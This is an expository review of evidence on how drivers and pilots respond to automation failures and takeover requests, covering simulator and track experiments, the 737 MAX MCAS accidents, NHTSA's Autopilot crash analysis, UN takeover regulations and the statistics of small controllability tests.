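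Half an hour of automation is long for an experiment but short compared with a commuter's use. Some studies, including those by Large and colleagues (2019) and Metz and colleagues (2021), have examined conditional automation over several days or sessions. The novelty of the first hour wears off over repeated sessions, but participants still come by appointment, an experimenter is still involved, and each takeover request prepares them for the next. These studies are therefore better suited to showing how people settle into using a system than how they respond to a first failure.

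Drivers learn from use mainly about situations they have already met. Russell and colleagues summarise two simulator studies of adaptive cruise control that illustrate this. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers a correct, an incomplete or a wrong description of the system, and drivers' mistaken ideas became more accurate with experience. Itoh (2012) found that drivers who had seen the system brake for vehicles that were slowing down came to expect it to brake for a stationary one, which it could not do. Months of smooth driving may therefore correct an owner's beliefs about how the system normally behaves while strengthening a false belief about an event that has not happened yet.

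In a further analysis of the 76 Swedish drivers, summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the half hour before the hazard. In the American experiment, drivers' trust rose over a session of about four hours. Both results make it plausible that distraction grows over longer use, but neither measures that growth. Researchers could track warning signs such as low visual attention over days or weeks without causing any failure.

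With longer use, drivers' responses to announced takeovers could improve in some ways and worsen in others. Practice makes the procedure familiar, but drivers may also grow comfortable enough to put their feet on the seat. Suppose a driver sitting normally needs 4.5 seconds to take over and one with their feet on the seat needs 11. If the share of drivers with their feet on the seat rises from 3% to 10%, the mean rises from 4.7 to 5.2 seconds, while the share who need more than ten seconds more than triples. If practice also made the other drivers half a second faster, the mean would stay at 4.7 seconds, and a multi-day study that reported only average takeover times would show no change.

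Practice with takeover requests offers little protection against silent failures, and an owner who has responded promptly to fifty requests may have learned to expect one whenever a takeover is needed.

### How a one-shot surprise experiment works

A one-shot experiment tests each person once, when that person has no particular reason to expect the event. The experiments above each use some of its elements:

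1. **A cover story.** The participants must believe that the session is about something else. The Volvo drivers heard that the purpose was to evaluate people's experience of autonomous driving. The researchers also turned away anyone who had taken part in a similar study.
2. **No practice takeover.** Practice teaches the procedure and also reveals what the experiment is about. For safety, participants still need to know how to regain control, so the experimenter tells them once that steering or braking overrides the system.
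3. **A long uneventful run.** The automation has to earn some trust before it fails.
4. **A single event.** The experiment ends there, because a participant who has met one event may expect another.
5. **Separate groups.** Since nobody can be surprised twice in the same way, the experimenter assigns people at random to different conditions and compares the groups.
6. **A check on the surprise.** Afterwards the experimenter asks whether the participant expected the event. Landman and colleagues delayed these questions until both stalls were over, so as not to arouse suspicion.
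7. **Debriefing.** The experimenter explains the deception. Victor and colleagues also asked participants not to tell their colleagues until later, which matters when everyone works for the same company.

None of the four main experiments follows the whole recipe.

| Experiment | What participants expected | Earlier events or practice | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landman and colleagues | A session on illusions | Eight practice recoveries, and for some the announced stall | Moving simulator |
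| Victor and colleagues | To supervise a car with known limits | For 16 of the 76, the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes earlier | Test track |
| Pipkorn and colleagues (2022) | A takeover request at some point | Several practice takeovers | Test track |
| Russell and colleagues | Abilities that matched or contradicted the car's own | Public-road drive and six trials on the track | Public road, then test track |

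Because of the earlier drift, the 28% crash rate combines 60 drivers facing their first failure with 16 facing their second. For the pilots, only the timing of the simulator stall was new.

Ethical concerns limit this method. Participants cannot give fully informed consent to an event they must not know about, so an ethics committee has to decide whether a general consent form and a later explanation are enough. The event may frighten people, and a real obstacle could injure them. The researchers therefore used a balloon car or a garbage bag on a closed track. Pipkorn and colleagues say they could not have run their scenario on a public road. Each safeguard makes the experiment less realistic. A driver on an empty track with two strangers in the back seat may be more careful than usual, or may assume that somebody will step in.

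### A first failure after months of private use

No experiment has yet tested the case that matters most for many safety arguments, where an owner who has used a system privately for months meets its first failure without warning. One-shot experiments surprise participants after only about half an hour of use, and multi-day studies last longer but still take place in sessions scheduled with a researcher.

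Researchers could get closer by recruiting people who have owned a particular model for a year and testing them once, on a track, in the same model. They would have to exclude owners who had already experienced the failure in question, and the test would still not take place in a private setting. Researchers could also ask owners for general consent at purchase and, months later, have the owners' cars issue an unneeded takeover request on a quiet road. This would measure responses to an announced request after real use, but only at moments too safe to resemble an emergency, and repeated requests would soon train the drivers.

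A silent failure is even harder to study. The researcher would have to let an owner's car drift or fail to brake in real traffic, with no safety driver or second steering wheel, and the most useful results would come from cases where the owner did not respond.

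## Accidents and field data from systems in service

The silent failures that researchers cannot stage happen in service, and investigators can reconstruct what the operator did from recorders, logs and video. The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case because its manufacturer had stated in advance how pilots would respond.

### A takeover assumption in an airliner

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

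Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, the crew had to use two cutout switches on the control stand. The pilots were already flying the aircraft, so they only had to notice that software was moving the stabilizer and take back control of it.

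Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of hazard. The grade determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the rating depended on pilots responding in time. Boeing made four assumptions, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

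- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- The crew follows the memorised procedures that it has trained.

These assumptions agreed with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that certification allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should easily overcome.

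In takeover terms, the safety assessment assumed that the pilot had a time budget of four seconds and would meet it with a probability of one. It did estimate other probabilities, though. For a more severe MCAS failure, it combined the chance of a system fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope.

Suppose a fault of this kind occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew copes, no aircraft is lost, but if one crew in ten fails, the fault destroys one aircraft per million hours, or one per 500,000 two-hour flights. That is five to six times the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes from all causes at the time, which was about one in 2.5 to 3 million flights.

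### Simulator tests without the alerts

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering flight simulator. The experimenters moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots repeated the assessment in a motion simulator, and the hazard rating stayed the same.

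Boeing told the NTSB that these tests examined how pilots respond to an MCAS activation, whatever its cause. The simulator therefore moved the stabilizer without reproducing a false sensor reading or its other effects. In a real aircraft, the same reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

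The Joint Authorities Technical Review found further differences between the tests and an airline flight:

- Test pilots know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it.
- Boeing's test pilots do not represent the range of pilots who fly for its customers.
- Nobody designed a human factors test for MCAS.
- The engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel.
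- One demonstration assumed three seconds of unwanted trim at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, three seconds gives 0.8.

A slower response was conceivable. The US House Transportation Committee, which investigated the aircraft, listed among its findings a 10-second MCAS test scenario that one of Boeing's test pilots described as "catastrophic".

### Three crews with the same fault

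A false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS on three flights within five months.

| Flight | First MCAS movement | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | 10 s | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | 10 s | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few incompletely | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | 9 s | Countered two movements, used the cutout switches, later apparently reconnected the trim | Crashed, 157 dead |

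On all three flights, the stick shaker was active and the crew had both disagreement alerts before MCAS first moved the stabilizer. No crew interrupted that first movement, which lasted nine or ten seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer moved 2.4 to 2.7 degrees, more than twice what certification had allowed for. The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches about three seconds after the movement ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. He may have pulled on the column earlier, so 12 seconds may overstate the time to his first control action.

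The crew that landed did not solve the problem at once either. After several trim movements, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and set the trim switches to cutout. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it out again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches.

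The next morning's crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. At one point they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes. They had started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and never identified the runaway stabilizer. They had far more practice with the failure than a laboratory participant gets, but undoing each movement did not show them its cause. The improvement that experimenters see at a second failure may depend on people understanding the first.

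By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false reading and told crews to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them after MCAS moved the stabilizer a second time. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. With the switches in cutout, they could trim it only with the manual wheel, which takes more force to turn at higher speeds and when the aircraft is further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the trim. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the nose dropped.

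This crew knew the decisive step but took it before correcting the trim. The surprised airline pilots in the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues also knew the recovery steps but did them out of order. A crew that has read a written warning can still take the right steps in the wrong order under pressure.

Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, said that neither accident crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It saw a parallel in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where a succession of failure messages did not help the crew find the underlying fault.

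The accidents are consistent with the first-failure effect, but its influence cannot be separated from that of other factors. Each crew was probably encountering an MCAS failure for the first time, and the pilots' manual did not mention the system because its description had disappeared from the draft in early 2016. But the crews also faced misleading alerts, heavy controls and a system that kept undoing their corrections. No crew encountered the fault on a second flight, so their first responses cannot be compared with later ones.

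### Where the four seconds came from

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers could use the default recognition time of one second without evidence and had to justify only a shorter one.

The figures began as instructions for test flights. A test pilot who has just triggered a malfunction could correct it instantly, so the guidance requires the pilot to wait three seconds after recognising it. The delay is a safeguard because it makes the test harder. Manufacturers then appear to have used the same three seconds to predict how quickly an airline pilot would respond on an ordinary flight, where the figure has no such justification and may be far too short.

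The evidence available to the panel pointed to longer response times. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. The airline pilots tested by Casner, Geven and Williams took substantially longer than the guidance allowed even when they expected the event, so surprise explains only part of the gap.

Members of the panel, who did not have to reach a consensus, recommended several changes:

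- The FAA should base recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that account for surprise and for the conditions of real flights.
- Manufacturers should supply a validated time for each failure, with all the alerts that accompany it.
- Test pilots should wait that long before they start to recover.
- Manufacturers should also test what happens when pilots do not act as assumed.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for new safety assessments of the 737 MAX, and of all other airliners certified in the United States, wherever a manufacturer had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, write those methods into its rules, and require displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

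Validating a response time for every failure would take many pilots, since each pilot can give only one surprised response to a given failure. The alternative is fail-safe design, which removes or limits a hazard so that safety does not depend mainly on the crew's response. The panel urged the FAA to enforce this approach, and Boeing applied it to MCAS by adding layers of protection to the software. According to Flightradar24, authorities worldwide kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while Boeing and regulators made changes.

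### Drivers who had time to see the hazard

The largest official account of drivers supervising partial automation comes from the investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA began with Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. Fortune (2022) reported that, in the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the crash. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still did not act.

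These drivers had a time budget of under one second from when the system disengaged, which is too short for almost anyone, but eight seconds from when the hazard came into view. Under partial automation the second measure is the right one, because the driver has no reason to wait for a signal.

The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a detailed analysis of 446 of them, based on video, event recorders and vehicle logs. In 143, the front of the car had struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

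| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds. In the 135 incidents where investigators could establish what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, although an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

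These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged, and NHTSA concluded that the criteria did not ensure attention. It judged Tesla an outlier among makers of similar systems, because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with wide freedom over where to use it. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. The findings describe Autopilot before December 2023, when Tesla recalled all cars with the system to strengthen its controls.

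In another 55 of the 446 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, by turning the wheel a little too hard, while the car continued to control its own speed. In 43 of these, the car left its lane and crashed within five seconds. The other partial systems that NHTSA tested suspended their steering while the driver steered and then resumed it, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched its steering off. Takeover experiments generally measure how long a person needs to resume control, so they provide little evidence about drivers who have resumed control without knowing it.

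### Why a crash file does not give a failure rate

The investigators looked only at crashes, so drivers who braked in time were never in the sample. The 82% is therefore not the share of drivers who fail to respond to a hazard. Two hypothetical fleets show how misleading the number can be. In each, 10,000 drivers meet a hazard that the system cannot handle.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who do not respond in time, all of whom crash | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
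| Drivers who respond but crash anyway | 22 | 220 |
| Total crashes | 122 | 1,220 |
| Share of crashes without a timely response | 82% | 82% |

The crash files of the two fleets would look the same, even though drivers in Fleet B are ten times as likely not to respond. To tell the fleets apart, an investigator would need to know how many drivers encountered the hazard and avoided a crash.

The same selection affects the visibility figures. An attentive driver who can see a stopped vehicle for ten seconds will nearly always avoid it, so almost all of the 19 crashes with that much warning involved inattentive or over-trusting drivers. These crashes show that some drivers fail even with ample time, but not how many do. The visibility times were also estimated afterwards by people who knew where the hazard was.

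Dividing crashes by the distance driven with the system on would give a crash rate, which is more useful, but the crash records are also incomplete. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. A manufacturer relying on these reports alone could miss about four in five police-reported crashes. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that had not triggered any notice to Tesla, and concluded that the true crash rate was uncertain.

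Successful takeovers rarely leave a public record. The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018 is an exception. Its crew handled the fault and landed, and investigators examined the flight in detail because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If maintenance staff had repaired the sensor overnight, this dangerous failure would probably have remained a few entries in a logbook. The three flights are not evidence that two crews in three lose control, because nobody would have searched for crews that coped on aircraft that never crashed.

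Owner complaints include failures that end without a crash. NHTSA (2026) closed an investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly for no visible reason, after reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in early 2026. The agency found little evidence of danger. Each report describes a failure that a driver got through safely but gives no response time. The counts alone also don't show whether the system improved or owners got used to the problem and stopped complaining.

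Even full investigations can end in dispute. The Ethiopian investigators focused their probable cause solely on MCAS activation. The American and French investigators then, unusually, published separate comments, and the NTSB (2022) explained that Ethiopia had left the NTSB's comments out of the final report. A researcher who sorts accidents into "system failed" and "crew failed to respond" has to take sides in such disputes, and that choice affects the totals.

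### Records of takeovers that went well

Manufacturers' logs could fill much of this gap. A car with conditional automation issues its own takeover requests, so it can record the time of each request, the driver's first action and every non-response. Such records can be large, since Liang and colleagues' average of 1.14 seconds comes from 1,143 manufacturer-reported takeovers. But this average, like those from simulators, leaves out drivers who never respond. The recorded drivers may also be unrepresentative of owners. A trained safety driver in a prototype is paid to watch for the event that surprises an owner, and may keep their hands near the controls all day. Times from test fleets are therefore best treated as measures of what an alert professional can do.

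To identify first failures, the log would also have to record how many requests of the same kind the driver had already received. A car can count its own requests, but it does not automatically identify whether the owner, a spouse or someone who has hired the car is driving. The driver may also have learned from a previous car with the same system. Unless each request is linked to a person, analysts cannot distinguish a driver's first request from later ones.

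The number of records needed is large but realistic. If none of *n* drivers fails to respond, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one driver in 1,000 ignores a first request, a manufacturer would need 3,000 first requests without a single non-response. If drivers average fifty requests each, a log of 150,000 requests would contain that many first requests. Reporting all 150,000 together would obscure the first-request failure rate. If 60 of the 3,000 first requests went unanswered and every later one succeeded, the first-request failure rate would be 2%, but the overall rate would be 0.04%.

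These figures apply to takeover requests, and a silent failure leaves no request in the log. Engineers could search for moments when a driver steered or braked sharply while the system was on, but they would miss drivers who did not react and include many who acted for other reasons.

### Field evidence and simulator evidence together

Accident data are much more useful for disproving a universal claim than for estimating a rate. Boeing's argument depended on every crew countering MCAS within seconds, and three known crews let its first movement run for nine or ten seconds, which is enough to refute that claim. The Autopilot crashes do not contradict the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, because that average leaves out drivers who never respond, and crash files consist largely of drivers who responded late or not at all. But the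 crashes do rule out using the average as the time allowed for a takeover, since in at least 59 of the 109 frontal crashes the driver had nearly twice that time or more.

Field data and experiments agree most closely on drivers who have the time and the physical readiness to act but do not. Tesla drivers with their hands on the wheel crashed into vehicles that had been visible for seconds, much as drivers did on the Swedish test track. Every driver on the track met the hazard, so the researchers could count those who avoided it, which is not possible from crash files. The crash files, however, cover private drivers in their own cars with no experimenter present. Together, the two sources make it hard to dismiss the failures on the track as a product of the experiment, but the track's 28% crash rate was measured in Volvo employees after half an hour of use.

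The comparison is weaker for announced takeovers. Autopilot's late release of control was not a request in the Level 3 sense, and the MAX crews received alerts that pointed to the wrong problem. Neither case shows whether an owner responds to a clear request with several seconds to spare, which is what most simulator studies measure.

Field data also do not measure the first-failure effect, because a vehicle's crash log covers the approach to the impact but not the driver's history with the system. A Tesla driver who hit a stationary vehicle may never have seen Autopilot miss one, or may have braked for a dozen that it missed and then trusted it to stop for this one. The two cases need different remedies, but the crash records do not distinguish them.

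## Takeover tests in the approval of road vehicles

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car, so the decision comes before crash records for that model accumulate. A technical service tests the model and audits the manufacturer's evidence, and an authority then approves every car of that type. For a car with conditional automation, the rules or the authority must specify how long the driver gets to respond to a takeover request and how much evidence of a response is enough.

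### Ten seconds before the car stops itself

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h when it took effect in January 2021, and has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

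A takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, starts this sequence:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it must do so on detection.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more insistent and includes a vibration or a similar cue.
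3. If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop, "earliest 10 s" after the start of the request.
4. The car brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. It stops in its lane, or in a safer place if it can change lanes.

After a severe failure, the car may begin the stop at once, and the driver then has no guaranteed ten seconds.

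The regulation in force requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it starts to stop, although Britain's Department for Transport describes the system as requiring the user to take over within that time. The request must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but the clauses on the request and the stop do not specify what share of drivers must manage this.

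At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres, so the takeover request for a planned exit has to come at least 524 metres ahead. The car may detect a sudden obstacle much later, because its sensors are only required to reach at least 150 metres at that speed, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop before an obstruction in its lane without relying on the driver.

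The car must also check that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car gives a warning, and a takeover request follows within 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep just after the last confirmation could be asleep for 45 seconds before the request and 55 seconds before the car begins to stop.

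### The simulator evidence

The time allowed for a takeover was shorter in early UN discussions. In November 2015, a working group on automated steering heard results from Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory (NTSEL). GlobalAutoRegs' *Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time* (2015) records the discussion. The Dutch representative said the measured values seemed to be the "minimum" because participants in the study had known something would happen. Sweden asked why drivers had responded faster without a warning than with one. Japan interpreted this as drivers relaxing when they expect a warning. The chair summed up with two seconds as the minimum and four as appropriate.

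SIP-adus, Japan's research programme on automated driving, summarised an NTSEL experiment from the same year. Thirty ordinary drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 system whose steering failed on a curve or during a lane change. They took one to two seconds to take hold of the wheel after the warning, and NTSEL concluded that they needed a margin of about two seconds.

The working group settled on four seconds for normal conditions, although GlobalAutoRegs records that the Netherlands called this "already the minimum". In a later exchange, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, Germany described four seconds as the worst case of a drowsy driver, after which the automatic stop would give more time. The working group had thus heard both the objection that forewarned participants give low figures and the reply that the car can stop itself five years before the regulation.

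The ten-second figure appears in a later NTSEL study of conditional automation. Sekine (2018), in *Issues related to human factors in international regulation activity of automated driving*, described simulator drivers who watched videos on the car's screen or played a game on a handheld touch pad. A takeover request came 5, 10 or 15 seconds before the system switched off. In one scenario, another vehicle then cut in and braked. In another, drivers had to leave a closing lane with cars approaching from behind at 120 km/h.

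Many drivers could hold the wheel within about five seconds, but NTSEL judged around ten seconds suitable because drivers need some margin to handle the car safely afterwards. Sekine's slides don't give the number of participants or the share who failed. They refer to a document that presented the results to the UN working group, but this doesn't establish that the group chose ten seconds because of those results.

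The study found no special concern with drivers watching videos on the car's screen, but some drivers with the touch pad did not notice the takeover request at all. The regulation requires the car to switch off entertainment on its own displays when it issues a request, but a phone or tablet in the driver's hands stays on.

British research has since compared people's takeover times with the ten-second rule. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports on 97 people who each completed eight simulator trials. They read magazines, played Tetris or mimed eating popcorn during automated drives of two to four minutes, until a planned request to take over. Some took longer than ten seconds, which the report gives as a reason to doubt that the period is adequate. However, the participants did not know about the ten-second limit. They had 30 seconds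 and were told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe.

The same caution applies to an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to Claims Journal (2017). Neither result shows how many drivers would miss a ten-second limit if the warning became increasingly urgent. Both sets of drivers were also forewarned.

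### Newer UN rules

UN Regulation No. 171, published on EUR-Lex, sets minimum safety requirements for driver assistance with partial automation, which "shall not adversely impact road safety and driver control over the vehicle behaviour". Its main safeguards include checking that drivers stay engaged and warning them when they do not. These checks provide evidence of attention, but some attentive drivers on the Swedish test track still hit the balloon car.

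A broader regulation followed on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is numbered 185 and covers automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as a common set of safety requirements with a shared method of validation. Some of the systems it covers will still depend on a person. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, warned against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise such systems and called for a clear definition of the "fallback user".

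Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) record Japan's representative explaining that approval under the new regulation will rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a safety argument in the form that a regulator reviews. If it relies on a fallback user, the manufacturer has to justify the takeover assumption, and the assessor has to judge whether the evidence comes from first-time or practised users.

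A paper from the Council of the EU listed changes to Nos. 157 and 171 for the same June session. Such changes take months to come into force, as did the original No. 157, which was adopted in June 2020 and applied from January 2021.

### Twenty drivers without a failure

Car makers' customary test of whether ordinary drivers can cope with a fault comes from a European code of practice for driver assistance and from ISO 26262, the standard on failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver can control it. As with Boeing's rating of MCAS, a better rating permits weaker protection in the design.

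Suppose a fault could make the steering assistance pull the car to the left. The manufacturer chooses a speed and a strength of pull and defines a pass, such as staying out of the next lane. At least 20 ordinary drivers then experience the fault in a simulator or on a track. If they all pass, the result counts under the standard as evidence, with 95% confidence, that about 85% of drivers can control the fault.

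The figure follows from a short calculation. If a share *p* of all drivers would fail, the probability that *n* randomly chosen drivers all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 20 drivers in a test handle a fault, the 95% upper confidence bound on the proportion of drivers who cannot handle it is 13.9%. A fault that about one driver in seven cannot handle would still pass the test one time in twenty, and a fault that one driver in twenty cannot handle would pass 36% of the time.

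| Drivers tested, none of whom failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

ISO 26262 accepts the 20-driver test for its middle class of controllable hazards, which at least 90% of drivers should be able to handle. Twenty passes are too few to establish 90%, which would take 29. The best class requires 99%, and a manufacturer would need 299 drivers without a failure to establish that, or 473 if one failed. Few manufacturers would run a surprise test with 299 people for every fault, so engineers usually rely on expert judgement for this class.

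Aviation researchers saw the same problem in flight simulators. In *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues note that even a well-designed simulation may involve only 8 to 10 pilots, which is often enough to evaluate routine performance but too few to infer statistically how pilots respond to rare abnormal events. Even if all ten pilots cope, the failure rate could still be about one in four.

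The code of practice calls for naive participants, meaning people with no more experience or knowledge of the system than a future customer. This excludes test drivers and engineers but not people who expect a fault, and most participants in a test of a new car will suspect that something is about to happen. The code counts sample size in "valid data sets" per scenario and doesn't specify that each one must come from a different driver's first exposure. A strict reading of "naive" would allow only one exposure per driver, because a driver who has just experienced the fault knows more than a new customer. But a manufacturer could follow the wording on sample size and still include practised responses.

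The bound also depends on which runs count as "valid". If one of 21 drivers does nothing and the experimenter discards the run as a misunderstanding, the remaining 20 give a bound of 13.9%. Counting that driver raises the bound to about 21%.

### Nine takeovers from each driver

Repeating the takeover with each driver makes a small test look much larger. If 20 drivers each complete nine takeovers without a failure, entering *n* = 180 in the formula gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate. But only 20 of the 180 were first takeovers, so the bound for first takeovers is still 13.9%.

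This mistake can make the failure rate for new users look too low. Suppose that one driver in twenty fails the first takeover and nobody fails a later one. In 36% of such tests, all 180 takeovers will succeed, and the manufacturer could then report a failure rate below 1.7% even though 5% of new users fail their first takeover. If the drivers practised beforehand, the test puts no upper limit on the first-time failure rate.

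Pooling also exaggerates what the test shows about later takeovers, because a driver who is slow once is likely to be slow again. Statisticians often allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = 180 / (1 + 8ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between takeovers by the same driver, and 8 is the number of takeovers per driver minus one. If ρ is 0.3, the 180 takeovers carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5.5%. If ρ is 1, drivers always repeat their first result, so the effective number of takeovers is 20 again.

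Larger studies face the same limit. The British simulator trials produced up to 776 takeovers, but at most 97 were a driver's first. If every takeover had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.4% for all takeovers, but the rate for first takeovers could still have been as high as 3.0%.

### What a generous time budget covers

A defender of current practice can answer that approval does not depend on a precise failure rate. A ten-second takeover window is nearly four times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Even if a first takeover takes one second longer than a later one, plenty of time remains.

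A longer takeover period helps drivers who are slow to respond, but not those who never do. If first takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a mean of 3.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, and 2% of drivers never respond, then about 0.8% of the responding drivers need more than ten seconds, and roughly 2.8% of all drivers miss that limit. Extending the period to 20 seconds removes nearly all the slow responses but lowers the total only to 2.0%. The assumed 2% matters most, and a test with 20 drivers cannot distinguish it from zero or from 10%.

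The slowest takeover times are also uncertain. On the Swedish test track, three of 33 forewarned drivers needed ten seconds or more to switch the automation off. Liang and colleagues conclude from their review that no fixed time budget can suit all drivers and situations. They also report that a very early request may look like a false alarm, which some drivers may ignore. NTSEL's participants did not always use extra time to take over more safely. Added seconds therefore help less and less, and a long takeover period may need a stronger warning at its end.

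### What the automatic stop covers

The automatic stop is a stronger defence, because a driver who ignores a request under No. 157 gets a braking car instead of a collision at full speed. The safety argument then needs the risk of harm per request:

risk = P(no takeover) × P(harm in the automatic stop) + P(takeover) × P(harm after the takeover)

Suppose that 13.9%, the worst rate compatible with 20 successes, of first-time users fail to respond, and that one automatic stop in 1,000 causes harm. The first term is then about 1.4 in 10,000 requests. The automatic stop makes the uncertain rate of human failure much less important, provided that the stop is that safe.

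The safety of the stop depends on where the car comes to rest. The regulation permits a stop in a motorway lane when the car cannot reach a better place, but it requires systems approved for more than 60 km/h to be capable of changing lanes during the stop. A severe failure could weaken this protection when the driver needs it, since the regulation allows for a car in that state not meeting all the requirements. If the system fails without warning the driver, the ten-second period does not begin.

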